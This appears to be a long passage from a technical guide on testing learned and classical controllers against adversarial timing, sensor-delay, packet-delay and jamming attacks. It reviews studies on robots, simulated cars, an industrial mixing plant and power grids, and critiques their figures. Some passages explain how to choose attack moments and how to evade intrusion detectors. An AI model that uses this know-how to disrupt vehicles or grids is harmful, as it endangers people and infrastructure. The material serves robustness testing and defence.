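Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of choosing ticks on simulated robots. Whenever a rule selected a tick, the attack applied one of three disturbances:

- Pulsed zeroing replaced the whole observation with zeros.
- Gaussian filtering blurred the combined sensor data.
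- Gradient-based noise changed each input by a fixed amount in the direction that most increased the policy's prediction error. This is the fast gradient sign method, and the amount was 0.3.

There were four timing rules. The simplest chose up to 40 ticks per episode at random. Another was the preference-gap rule with β = 0.3, and the other two were new.

Weighted majority combines advice from several experts, and here each action counts as an expert. Every action starts with a weight w of 1. On each tick the attacker reads the Q-values, calculates a gap from scores proportional to w·exp(−Q), and attacks if the gap exceeds β. To carry information from earlier ticks into later decisions, it then multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η·Q), where η = √(2·ln d / T) for d actions and T ticks. With four actions and 1,000 ticks, η is about 0.053, so an action with a Q-value of 2 loses about 10%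 of its weight. The paper's bound for this procedure compares its accumulated loss with that of the best single action in hindsight, and does not guarantee anything about the damage to the robot or the number of attacks.

The last rule was a black-box evolutionary search that had no access to the policy's parameters. It drew candidate attackers from a probability distribution, ran them, and shifted the distribution towards those that scored best. A candidate's score was the negative absolute value of the robot's reward. This is a questionable choice in a task with negative rewards, because a reward of −5 scores the same as +5, so pushing the reward below zero does not improve the score.

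There were three tasks. A two-jointed arm earned 0.1 for every tick that its hand was at the goal. A vehicle collected yellow bananas for +1 each and lost 1 for each blue one. A small simulated car followed a track using camera images. Yang and colleagues trained each policy with DQN and with A3C, a method that learns action probabilities directly. The mean rewards were:

| Task and training method | No attack | Random timing | Preference gap | Weighted majority | Black-box search |
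|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the arm with DQN, perturbations at random times cut the reward by about 25%, while those timed by weighted majority cut it by 86%. Every selection rule did more harm than random timing in every row. The differences among the rules were often small. For example, the arm's rewards under weighted majority (4.2 ± 1.0) and the preference gap (5.2 ± 1.2) overlap.

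The table does not show how much of this harm came from pulsed zeroing, because each figure is an average over 30 runs, ten for each of three types of disturbance. The average of 4.2 could come from a reward of 4.2 under all three types, or from 0 under two of them and 12.6 under the third.

The rules may also have differed in how often they attacked. Random timing was capped at 40 ticks per episode, while the two threshold rules attacked whenever the gap was large enough. The paper reports no attack counts for any rule. A reward of 30.2 at 0.1 per tick implies an episode of at least 302 ticks, so the random attacker disturbed at most 13% of them. If the preference-gap rule selected 25% of ticks, as it did on average in the Atari tests, it attacked about twice as often as random timing, or more. The experiment shows that the threshold rules' attacks were harmful, but not that better timing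 caused the whole difference from random attacks.

It is also unclear how the arm's DQN policy worked. DQN needs a finite list of actions, but Yang and colleagues describe the policy's commands as four continuous torques and do not explain how they converted them into such a list.

A tester using pulsed zeroing should find out what a zero represents in the policy's inputs. If the inputs are scaled so that zero is the average, an observation of all zeros describes an ordinary situation. In unscaled data, a zero from a distance sensor may mean that the robot is touching a wall. Zeroing also differs from losing a measurement when the receiver keeps the last value, because the policy then gets a stale observation instead of zeros. It is easy to detect when 33 inputs all drop to exactly zero on the same tick, so zeroing fits an attacker whose stealth entry on the threat-model form is "none".

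### Attackers that learn when to strike

These experiments, from 2017 to 2021, established the main ways of choosing which ticks to attack. More recent attacks tend to drop the hand-set threshold and develop the antagonist idea. A threshold wastes a small budget if the weaker opportunities come first. Suppose the gaps on four successive ticks are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the threshold is 0.5, and the budget is two perturbations. The attacker perturbs the first two ticks and cannot perturb the last two, where the gaps are larger.

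*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by giving the attacking policy the number of attacks it has left, along with the state of the traffic and the action that the driving policy would take without interference. The attacking policy outputs a trigger and a target action, and a standard method then generates the disturbance. Training episodes end when the attack budget runs out, so that the attacker does not learn from long stretches in which it can do nothing. Its only reward is 1 for a collision. Using the negative of the driving policy's reward, as the antagonist attack does, might have taught the attacker to slow the car down, since the driving policy earns reward for speed.

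The test was a left turn across traffic at a junction without signals, simulated in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policy controlled only acceleration and braking, and each episode lasted at most 30 ticks. This table gives the results over 100 episodes with disturbances generated by the fast gradient sign method. PPO, SAC and TD3 are general training methods, while FNI-RL is designed for safe driving.

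| Driving policy | Collisions without attack | Collisions with learned trigger | Mean ticks attacked | Collisions when attacking every tick | Mean ticks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.5 | 98% | 17.4 |
| SAC | 0% | 88% | 2.7 | 94% | 20.1 |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% | 2.0 | 100% | 17.4 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% | 2.8 | 100% | 16.7 |

Two or three well-chosen attacks therefore caused nearly as many collisions as attacking continuously. Raising the cap from five attacks to ten increased the collision rate for FNI-RL from 86% to 94%, while the number of attacks used stayed near three. Traffic had a larger effect, with the attack on FNI-RL causing collisions in 64% of episodes in light traffic and 96% in heavy traffic. Light traffic produces fewer critical moments, so a tester who uses only those scenarios will find fewer of them.

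Fan and colleagues also let the attacker replace the action directly. Against the PPO policy, this caused a collision every time, with an average of 1.6 attacks. A tester can add this run to check the timing. If replacing the action causes a crash but disturbing the observations does not, the timing is good and the policy is resisting the disturbance.

The experiment's "random attack" baseline chose random target actions but attacked on every tick, about 25 times per episode, so it does not show how well three randomly timed attacks would work. The headline efficiency figures come from a score that multiplies the collision rate by exp(−0.05 × attacks). For PPO, the learned trigger scores 0.85 and attacking on every tick scores 0.41, but with a constant of 0.005 the scores would be 0.95 and 0.90. The collision rate and the attack count are easier to interpret separately. The paper calls its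 attacker black-box, but the two methods that generate its disturbances normally use the policy's gradients. A tester who copies this attack should therefore enter "white-box" on the form unless a substitute model supplies the gradients.

Work from 2026 has extended the learned attacker. Xiong and Chang's attacker learns both when to insert a stale observation and which sensor to target, and it also receives its remaining budget as an input. Its reward depends on whether a collision occurs within a fixed number of ticks after an attack, so it gets no credit for unrelated crashes much later. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* focuses on how to attack, and links the disturbances on different ticks instead of computing each separately.

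Attacking at scattered ticks may be unrealistic for some attackers. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that many critical-moment attacks require access to the victim at arbitrary times. In simulated robotics tasks, they restricted the attacker to a short run of consecutive ticks and found that this was as effective as attacking separate ticks. In some situations, attacks on isolated key moments failed to do enough harm.

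The water-level loop from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the loop has a gain of 0.5 and no delay, and each attack makes the sensor read 0.8 cm too low for one tick. One attack raises the level from 0 to 0.4 cm. A second on the next tick raises it to 0.6 cm, and a third to 0.7 cm. If the attacker waits until tick 5 for the second attack, the loop has almost recovered and the level reaches only 0.41 cm. A learned policy may have sharper critical moments than this linear loop, but the effects of consecutive attacks build up in the same way. Consecutive attacks are also much easier to search. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five ticks out of 100, but only 96 windows of five consecutive ticks, so a tester can try every window.

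### Comparing timing rules with equal budgets

To measure the effect of timing, the tester should vary only the timing and give each rule for choosing ticks the same policy, starting states, type and size of disturbance, and number of attacked ticks. The comparison should include random ticks, regularly spaced ticks and a single block at the start of the episode. The block matters because a learned attacker sometimes does no better than this simple attack. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, learned jamming was no more efficient than jamming from the first tick on two of three tasks.

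For a threshold rule, the tester can record the gaps in undisturbed runs and set β so that the expected number of selected ticks equals the budget. The attack will change the states that the policy visits, so the actual number will drift from the expected one. A hard cap keeps the number within the budget, and the tester should report how many attacks each rule used. A low count may only mean that a crash ended the episode early. The every-tick attack on the PPO driving policy, for example, used an average of 17.4 attacks out of a possible 30, largely because the car had already crashed.

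Testers can also check whether the timing mattered by recording the ticks that a rule selects and repeating the run with the attacks moved five or ten ticks later. If the damage disappears, the timing was responsible. If it stays the same, the disturbance was probably strong enough to work at almost any moment, which is a more basic weakness in the controller than a poor response at critical ticks.

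### False commands to a car-like robot

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations and concerns false observations. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, studied false commands instead, and ran experiments on a physical robot as well as in simulation. The robot steers with its front wheels and follows a reference path. An ordinary, unlearned controller calculates its speed and steering angle. An attacker who can read the sensor data on the network learns by deep reinforcement learning what to add to those commands, and a second learned controller adds a correction:

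command = ordinary command + attack + correction.

The attacker tries to increase the path error while using little energy. A limit on energy differs from a limit on the number of ticks attacked because larger disturbances use more of it. If energy is the sum of the squared disturbances, for example, one disturbance of size 3 uses as much energy as nine of size 1, so the attacker has to choose between one large disturbance at a critical moment and small ones over a longer period.

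The robot's motion model shows what a brief false steering command can do. Its heading θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = (v/L)·tan φ,

where v is the speed, L the distance between the front and rear axles, and φ the steering angle. Take an invented robot that drives straight at 1 m/s with L = 0.3 m. A false steering angle of 5° for 0.2 s turns it by about 3.3°. If nothing corrects the heading, the robot then moves 5.8 cm sideways for every metre it travels. In an open hall this leaves time for a correction, while just before a narrow doorway it may not.

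Wu and colleagues use Lyapunov theory to prove that the robot is stable under the learned countermeasure. They define stability to mean that the error after t ticks is at most c·λᵗ times its initial size, with c positive and λ between 0 and 1. With c = 2 and λ = 0.9, for example, the error after 20 ticks is at most about 24% of its initial size. They also report that their earlier learned controllers, designed without an attacker in mind, failed under the attack. The proof assumes that the wheels don't skid or slip, so a tester should include slippery floors in the physical trials.

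Simple retraining can help against false observations too. Kos and Song continued training their Pong policy while disturbing every frame. The policy became more resistant, even to disturbances larger or smaller than those used in training, but they warn that it may still be vulnerable to disturbances generated by other methods. The tester should train a new attacker against the retrained controller, because one trained on the old version may strike at moments that are no longer critical.

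## Testing delayed and misaligned data

A car driving at 10 m/s with a controller that runs at 20 ticks a second moves half a metre per tick. A camera image that is ten ticks old therefore shows the road from 5 m further back. The image is unaltered, but a policy that treats it as current will steer and brake for a place the car has already left.

Delaying every sensor equally gives the policy data that are old but still aligned with each other. Delaying only one sensor makes its data both old and misaligned with the rest, so it is hard to tell whether the delay itself or the misalignment caused a failure.

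### A bound on the action error

A policy π is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for any two observations o₁ and o₂,

|π(o₁) − π(o₂)| ≤ L·|o₁ − o₂|.

The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the action can change per unit of change in the observation. Xiong and Chang apply this to delay. Suppose an attacker replaces the reading of sensor m with the one from n ticks earlier and leaves the other sensors alone. If the distance between two observations is the sum of the distances for each sensor, the terms for the untouched sensors are all zero, which leaves

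|π(o'(t)) − π(o(t))| ≤ L·|oₘ(t−n) − oₘ(t)|.

The action error is therefore at most L times the change in the delayed signal. If the signal changes by at most v per second and a tick lasts h seconds, the error is at most L·v·n·h.

Suppose a policy brakes according to the distance to the car in front, and its command changes by at most 0.4 m/s² for each metre. If the policy's car approaches a parked car at 10 m/s with a reading ten ticks old, the measured distance is 5 m too long and the command can be wrong by up to 2 m/s². If both cars are moving at the same speed, the distance has not changed, so the old reading does no harm. An attacker with a limited budget should therefore wait until the signal is changing quickly.

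The bound is less useful for policies that work from images. L is a worst case over all observations, and for a large neural network it can be so high that the bound allows almost any action. Distance between images is also a poor measure of danger, since a cloud's shadow changes more pixels than a distant child stepping off the kerb. A policy that picks from a finite list of actions is not Lipschitz continuous, because a tiny change in the observation can switch it from accelerating to braking.

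A bound on the action error, even an exact one, is not enough to predict whether the machine will fail. In the water-level loop with a gain of 0.8, L is 0.8 and the bound is exact because the controller is linear, but the level settles with one tick of delay and diverges with two. To predict this, a tester also needs to know how the machine responds to a series of wrong actions.

Xiong and Chang use a related approximation to work out which sensor an attacker should delay. For small changes, the action error is roughly the policy's sensitivity to a sensor multiplied by the change in that sensor's data. The data may change too much over ten ticks for this approximation to hold. Xiong and Chang also suggest that numerical inputs such as speed often have more influence than images, because these inputs affect the commands more directly.

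A tester who has the policy can measure the action error directly by recording a normal run and giving the policy each observation twice, once unchanged and once with one sensor's data n ticks old, then comparing the two actions. This shows which ticks and sensors to try first in the simulator, where a wrong action affects what happens next.

### The Split Temporal Adversary

Xiong and Chang's attack, the Split Temporal Adversary (STA), uses reinforcement learning to find moments when an attack would be harmful. They tested it on driving policies in the CARLA simulator (version 0.9.13), using the Town02 map with dense traffic and clear weather. Each policy receives a front-camera image and a list of numbers containing the car's speed and planned waypoints, and outputs steering and throttle. Xiong and Chang trained the policies with PPO, SAC and their own reimplementation of DARRL, a method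 for making driving policies resist disturbed observations.

STA stores recent observations in a history buffer with ten entries. On each tick it makes two separate choices:

- Whether to attack. STA outputs a number, and an attack takes place if the number is above zero and some budget remains.
- Which data to replace, either the camera image or the numerical inputs. The version from ten ticks earlier takes the place of the current one.

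During training, STA updates its choice of sensor only on ticks when it attacked, because other ticks don't show whether the choice was good. The order of steps in the buffer matters when rebuilding the attack. In the published algorithm, STA retrieves the old reading before it stores the current one. If it stored the current one first, a ten-entry buffer would reach back only nine ticks.

The attack budget was 30 replacements in an episode of at most 50 ticks. Xiong and Chang compared STA with two attackers that chose ticks at random, and with ADV, a learned attacker that chooses when to disturb the values of observations. They also tested a driving policy based on a vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, with the mean number of attacks per episode in brackets.

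| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Random ticks, one random sensor | 4.0 (29.5) | 4.0 (29.8) | 4.4 (29.8) | 0.0 (30.0) |
| Random ticks, both sensors | 12.0 (28.9) | 5.2 (29.7) | 6.8 (29.5) | 2.0 (29.9) |
| ADV | 16.8 (29.4) | 16.8 (29.5) | 32.2 (28.9) | 2.0 (30.0) |
| STA | 35.6 (24.2) | 18.2 (25.6) | 18.6 (26.1) | 62.0 (27.0) |

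Each rate comes from 250 episodes, 50 for each of five random seeds. On PPO, STA caused more than twice as many collisions as ADV with 18% fewer attacks, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. On SAC, their rates differ by 1.4 percentage points, or three or four episodes, which is too few to be good evidence that STA is stronger.

On DARRL, ADV did much more damage than STA, which is odd because DARRL is supposed to resist the kind of disturbance that ADV makes. Xiong and Chang trained all their driving policies on clean observations, so they may have left out the part of DARRL's training that makes it robust. Three of the rates (18.2%, 18.6% and 32.2%) cannot be exact, since any rate from 250 episodes is a multiple of 0.4%. The errors may be small, but they affect the comparisons on SAC and DARRL.

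Under random delays to one sensor, PPO's collision rate was 4.0% (10 collisions), compared with 6.8% (17 collisions) under no attack. That difference could easily be chance, and the rate rose slightly for SAC and DARRL. The delays probably had little effect, even though the attacker replaced data on about 30 ticks per episode. A tester who injected only random delays to one sensor would have passed a PPO policy that crashes in more than a third of episodes under STA.

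The thirty-tick budget is very large, however, at 60% of the longest possible episode. If the history buffer starts empty, STA can't use the first ten ticks, because no ten-tick-old reading exists yet, and the budget covers 75% of the rest. In Fan and colleagues' left-turn experiments, two or three false observations caused a collision in most episodes. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but STA can't be called a sparse attack.

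With such a large budget, a simpler attack might do as well as STA. None of the baselines delays the data over a single run of consecutive ticks, so it is unclear how much STA gains from selecting which ticks to attack. A tester can add this baseline and repeat the experiment with budgets of 3, 5, 10 and 20. STA also assumes an attacker who can replay old readings, so the tester should separately test an attacker who can only delay data.

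Xiong and Chang's results do not separate the effect of misaligned sensor data from the effect of old data, though they attribute the collisions to misalignment. When the random attacker delayed both sensors by the same amount, their readings stayed aligned, but the PPO policy crashed three times as often as when only one sensor was delayed. The age of the data may matter more than misalignment here, although delaying both sensors also replaces more of the policy's input.

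The vision-language policy gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. STA could delay only the policy's images, because the written instruction stays the same throughout an episode. If the random attackers also delayed only images, the choice of ticks explains the whole difference between 0–2% and 62%. This evidence covers only one policy and one map.

### DejaVu and camera–lidar misalignment

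Many robots use one learned model to detect objects and a separate controller to act on the result. DejaVu, an attack by Shahriar and colleagues, targets the detection step by misaligning camera images and lidar scans. They tested it on trained models by delaying the data from one or both sensors by up to five frames in KITTI and nuScenes, two datasets recorded from real cars.

The score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 here. It rewards a model for finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately, and penalises false detections. These are the scores for cars with a delay of one frame:

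| Delayed sensor | MVXNet model, KITTI | BEVFusion model, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| Lidar | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | About the same as lidar alone | 9.6 |

The fall from 84.1 to 9.7 could happen even if the model still detected most cars, because KITTI's usual rule counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70%. In one frame (0.1 s), a car approaching at a relative speed of 10 m/s moves 1 m. If a predicted 4 m box lies 1 m behind the true one, the boxes share 3 m out of a combined 5 m, an overlap of 60%. A model that detected every car but placed each one 1 m too far back would therefore score close to zero. Whether an error of 1 m causes a crash depends on the controller.

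Frame length also differs between the two datasets. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so if a frame in that test means one labelled frame, a one-frame delay was five times as long as in KITTI. This might explain why longer lidar delays barely lowered BEVFusion's score any further, since many objects would already have moved too far in half a second to count as found. A tester should specify delays in seconds or control ticks so that others can compare the results.

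BEVFusion scored lowest when both sensors were one frame late and so still aligned with each other. As with STA on PPO, delayed data caused serious errors even without misalignment.

For tracking, by contrast, Shahriar and colleagues found that MMF-JDT, a model that follows cars from frame to frame, relied more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%. This measure accounts for missed cars, false detections and confusion of one car with another. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy fell by only 1.4%, but when each had random delays of up to five frames, it fell by 60.5%.

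The 1.4% figure needs careful interpretation because the score seems to hardly penalise old data. Five frames are half a second, so every car's position was well out of date, yet the score barely changed. A controller that has to avoid those cars would still be affected. Testers should judge the effect of a delay by the robot's behaviour, such as how close it comes to other vehicles. They should test with one sensor late, with all sensors equally late, and with each sensor late by a different, changing amount.

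Shahriar and colleagues also attacked the clock on a hardware testbed of four small computers. Two replayed camera and lidar recordings, one combined the data, and the attacker used the fourth to take over as the network's reference clock. This clock set the time back by 0.20 s every 0.22 s. The sensor software does not publish messages with timestamps earlier than the last one, so each step back briefly stopped it from publishing data. When publishing resumed, measurements from different moments had similar timestamps, and the software paired them. The true time gap between paired measurements and the true age of the data both rose above the software's tolerance of 0.10 s.

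DejaVu's driving tests used Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker repeatedly sent old lidar scans with new timestamps. In one scene, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. These scenes show what a learned detector's errors can do to the car, so DejaVu tested more than perception, although Xiong and Chang describe it as a test of perception only. The scenes don't provide a collision rate. They also don't show how a learned driving policy would respond, because Autoware's planning and control are mostly conventional.

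Shahriar and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacker needs access to the car's internal network and detailed knowledge of it, and that natural variation in network delay might make the attack less precise.

### Selective packet delay in an industrial plant

Delays can also do damage that isn't visible at any single moment. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) delayed packets on a physical testbed that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a main tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that follows fixed rules, opens the filling valve and closes it when the level reaches the set point. The attacker and the intrusion detectors are learned, but the controller is not.

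If the level reading or the command to close the valve arrives late, liquid keeps flowing. In an invented example, a 10-litre batch fills at 0.5 litres a second. A delay of 0.6 s at the end adds 0.3 litres, an error of 3%. The same delay halfway through adds nothing, because the valve should be open anyway.

The attack divides the work between two learned agents. A scheduler decides how long to wait and how long the delay should last, and a disturber decides which packets to delay. Their shared reward is

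α·(disturbance to the process) + β·(1 − detectability),

so a larger β makes them more cautious. A single agent that made all these choices needed about 1,200 training episodes to converge, while the pair needed 450. STA also separates when to attack from what to delay, though it trains one policy with two outputs.

Pasikhani and colleagues trained the agents in simulation and then ran them on the testbed. Over 100 runs, a cautious strategy caused a 3% error in reaching the set point, and an aggressive one caused 9%. In a separate validation run with the weights they chose for the cautious strategy (α = 0.55, β = 0.45), throughput was 4.1% lower and actuator cycles were 7.9% higher. They treat the extra cycles as a sign of faster wear, which is plausible, but they did not measure damage to valves.

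The agents choose when to attack using Lin and colleagues' preference-gap rule, which is doubtful here. The rule originally measured the victim's preferences, but a PLC with fixed rules has no action probabilities, so the gap presumably comes from the attacker's own policy. A large gap would then show that the attacker strongly prefers one option, but the moment may not be critical for the plant.

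The attack was much harder to detect when the attacker knew the detectors. Five learned detectors caught 84–99% of randomly delayed traffic. They caught about 70% when the attacker was trained but had no knowledge of them, and roughly half of their alarms were false. When the attacker had full knowledge of them, they caught less than 0.3%. The paper also reports a stealth score (one minus the share of attacks caught) of 0.88 for the chosen weights. That score cannot describe the attacker without knowledge, because a detection rate of 70% would give a score of only 0.3.

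Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to transfer best to batch processes, where normal variation can hide small delays. In fast motion control, a delay of a few milliseconds may be obvious or cause an immediate fault. To test a learned controller for a batch process, the tester can replace the PLC with it, train a new attacker against it, and compare its set-point errors with the PLC's.

### Delay attacks on power-grid frequency

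A power grid runs at a nominal 50 or 60 Hz, and its frequency falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Automatic generation control (AGC), also called load frequency control, corrects the frequency by sending regular commands to power stations. Most of the delay experiments concern classical controllers, which use a formula chosen by an engineer. One common formula is proportional-integral control, where the command depends on the current error and the sum of past errors.

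In *Assessing and Mitigating Impact of Time Delay Attack*, Lou, Tran and colleagues simulated such a controller on a grid with 37 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The attacker delayed every command by the same number of ticks without changing its content. They distinguish stability from safety: a system is stable if limited disturbances cause only limited swings, and safe if those swings stay within a specified range. For a 60 Hz grid, that range is about 59.5 to 60.5 Hz. Outside it, generators or consumers may disconnect automatically and cause a blackout.

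A stable system can still be unsafe. With a gain of 0.8 and one tick of delay, the water-level loop always settles, but if it starts 1 cm above the set point, it overshoots to 0.76 cm below. If the tank can tolerate only 0.5 cm below the set point, the delay has caused a failure that a stability test would not detect.

In Lou and colleagues' simulations, stability depended only on the delay and the total load on the grid. Safety also depended on the size of load changes and how the load was spread across the buses. Testing every delay under a single load pattern can therefore find the stability limit but not the safety limit. Lou and colleagues use these results to choose a response to an attack. The response first adjusts the controller's gain and cuts off some consumers only if that is not enough.

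They also give a small example that settles with a delay of two ticks and diverges with three. Putting the printed matrices into the printed tick-by-tick equation does not reproduce this result, because that system diverges even without delay. The matrices appear to describe a continuous-time system.

Lou and colleagues assume a constant delay, and results for changing delays conflict. In *Random delay attack and its applications on load frequency control* (2019), Wu, Weng and colleagues found that random delays to a series of commands quickly made a simulated system diverge, even when the controller compensated for delay. The disturbance also spread to connected areas of the grid. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) reports the opposite for a battery that helps to regulate frequency. A constant delay of 4 s caused growing oscillations, but random delays between 8 and 12 s did so only occasionally.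 Other settings may have differed between the runs, because delays of at least 8 s seem unlikely to do less harm than a 4 s delay in the same loop. A tester should include both constant and random delays, since neither is reliably worse.

The battery experiments also found no meaningful difference between delaying measurements and delaying commands, as expected when only the total delay matters.

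A late command can cause harm even without a feedback loop. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) studies commands that tell equipment to change its power consumption. Suppose a grid operator orders a cut of 10 MW for one hour. If an attacker blocks the command, consumption is 10 MW too high for that hour. If the command arrives two hours late, consumption is 10 MW too high for that hour and later 10 MW too low for another hour, so the total deviation is twice as large. However, an attacker would need to control a lot of equipment to have a large effect on the grid's frequency. The paper cites an estimate that a 1 Hz shift would take control of 2 to 3.5 times the grid's frequency containment reserve, the power held ready for sudden imbalances.

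There is much less evidence on learned controllers. *DRL2FC* (2024) compares a frequency controller trained by deep reinforcement learning with three conventional ones on a simulated two-area grid. Only the learned controller returned the frequency to its nominal value under attack, but the attacks falsified data rather than delaying it. A controller that resists false data may still fail when its data is delayed, just as the driving policies' resistance to ADV did not predict their resistance to STA.

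In *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to damp oscillations between distant parts of a simulated 68-bus grid despite communication delays. The training penalised bad worst-case results as well as poor average ones. The controller performed better than conventional delay-compensation methods when those methods had a wrong estimate of the delay. This is encouraging because an attacker can make any estimate wrong. But the delays came from ordinary communication, not from an attacker trying to do the most harm, and damping oscillations is a different task from restoring the grid's frequency.

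To fill this gap, a tester can test a learned frequency controller under Lou and colleagues' conditions, combining each delay with several total loads, load patterns and load changes, and repeat the runs with a well-tuned proportional-integral controller as a baseline. For each run, the tester should record the largest frequency deviation and whether the system settled. The tester should then repeat the tests with random delays and with an attacker trained to choose the delays.

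## Testing pulsed and sparse loss of communication

Blocking a channel causes a delay that grows until the channel opens again. With hold-last, ten lost commands in a row act like a delay that climbs to ten ticks and then disappears. An attacker with a limited amount of jamming can use it for one long interruption or many short ones, and must choose when each begins. Formulas show which interruptions a linear controller can tolerate, but give only rough guidance for a learned one.

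### Limits on frequency and duration

The simplest pulsed attack blocks the channel for a fixed time, pauses for a fixed time and repeats. It has a frequency, in bursts per second, and a blocked share, which is the fraction of time that the channel is unavailable. The wireless drone in the earlier threat model faced at most 0.2 s of blocking in every 2 s. If the attacker uses the full 0.2 s in a single burst every 2 s, the frequency is 0.5 bursts per second and the blocked share is 10%.

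A real attacker need not keep to a regular rhythm. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-state stabilizing control under denial-of-service*, therefore work out which frequencies and durations of attack a control system can tolerate, without assuming a particular pattern. Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa (2019), in *An Overview on Denial-of-Service Attacks in Control Systems*, write the two limits as

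blocked time up to time t ≤ κ_D + ρ_D·t,

number of bursts up to time t ≤ κ_F + ρ_F·t.

Here ρ_D is the long-run blocked share and ρ_F the long-run frequency. The constants κ_D and κ_F allow the attacker some extra blocking at the start. De Persis and Tesi's controller is sure to remain stable if

Δ*·ρ_F + ρ_D < ω,

where Δ* is the longest time between two attempts to transmit, and ω depends on the machine and its controller. The frequency matters because communication does not resume the instant a burst ends. The controller may have to wait up to Δ* for its next attempt, so each burst can cost that much more than its own length.

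Suppose the drone's controller transmits every 0.02 s and ω is 0.2, an invented value. Three attacks then compare as follows:

| Attack | Bursts per second | Blocked share | Δ*·ρ_F + ρ_D | Stability guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One burst of 0.2 s every 2 s | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Ten bursts of 0.02 s every 2 s | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| One burst of 0.001 s at every transmission | 50 | 0.05 | 1.05 | No |

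The last attack stops every command while occupying the channel for only 5% of the time. Cetinkaya and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a fixed transmission schedule can do this, so a limit on duration alone does not protect a controller that transmits periodically. A tester who counts the attack budget in ticks avoids the problem, because a burst that destroys one command uses one tick however short it is. If the budget is in seconds or energy, it also needs a limit on the number of bursts.

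Counting the budget from the start of the run leaves another loophole. With ρ_D = 0.1 and κ_D = 0, an attacker who stays quiet for 100 s can then block the channel continuously for 11 s. Wind and other disturbances keep the machine from ever resting exactly at its set point, so it can move very far away during a block that long. De Persis and Tesi close this loophole by applying the same limits to every time window, which makes the longest possible burst κ_D/(1 − ρ_D). With κ_D = 0.18 s, that is 0.2 s, which matches the drone's limit of 10 blocked ticks in any 100.

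In a linear system, κ_D and κ_F affect how far the state strays but not whether it eventually returns. In a nonlinear system they can also affect whether it returns, because one long burst may carry the machine out of the region where its controller works. Neural network policies are nonlinear, so a tester has to vary the length of the longest burst as well as the average share of communication that is blocked.

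### How cautious the guarantee is

An earlier paper gives a formula that a tester can evaluate by hand. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, consider a linear machine dx/dt = Ax + Bu with feedback u = Kx and a hold-last actuator. Their main result assumes that the controller can transmit as soon as a burst ends, so it contains no frequency term. The system is stable if the blocked share is below

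(λ − σ·μ·‖BK‖) / (λ + ρ*).

The rate λ is how fast the state shrinks when communication works, and μ allows for a temporary rise before the state shrinks. The norm ‖BK‖ measures the strength of the feedback, and σ is how much drift, relative to the size of the state, is allowed before the controller sends an update. The last term, ρ*, is a cautious estimate of how fast the state can grow during a burst.

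In the system dx/dt = x + u with feedback u = −2x, x grows like eᵗ without feedback and shrinks like e⁻ᵗ when feedback is working, so λ = 1. If the controller updates almost continuously (σ close to 0), the formula gives ρ* = 4 and a limit of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

This example can be checked directly. If a burst begins at x = 1, the actuator holds u = −2, and after t seconds x = 2 − eᵗ. The magnitude of x never exceeds eᵗ, and normal operation shrinks it by a factor of e every second. The loop therefore remains stable under any attack that blocks communication less than 50% of the time in the long run. This threshold is more than twice the formula's limit of 20%.

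Some attacks with a much higher blocked share are also harmless. Bursts of 1 s with gaps of 0.1 s block the channel 91% of the time, yet each cycle multiplies x by about −0.65, so x settles. Lengthening the bursts to 2 s raises the blocked share only to 95%, but the actuator then holds an old correction long enough to overshoot badly, and each cycle multiplies x by −4.9.

An attack that breaks the sufficient condition may therefore do no harm. A tester can find the real limit for a learned controller by running a grid of burst and gap lengths, starting each pattern at several points in the machine's motion, and recording the failure rate for each combination.

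### When grouped losses do the most damage

An attacker who can block a fixed number of messages often does the most harm by blocking them in a row. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove this for a linear system with random noise in *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*. A sensor sends the state to the controller by radio on every tick, and the controller predicts the state from a model when a measurement is missing. The attacker can make n attacks per active period and then has to rest. Harm is measured as the average of the squared state and squared commands, each with a weight. The expected harm is greatest when all n attacks are consecutive.

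This happens because the prediction error grows with each consecutive loss. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the state doubles on each tick without control, and noise with a variance of 1 is added. After one lost measurement, the variance of the prediction error is 1. After two in a row it is 4·1 + 1 = 5, and after three it is 4·5 + 1 = 21. The variances therefore add up to 27 over three consecutive losses, compared with 3 over three isolated losses.

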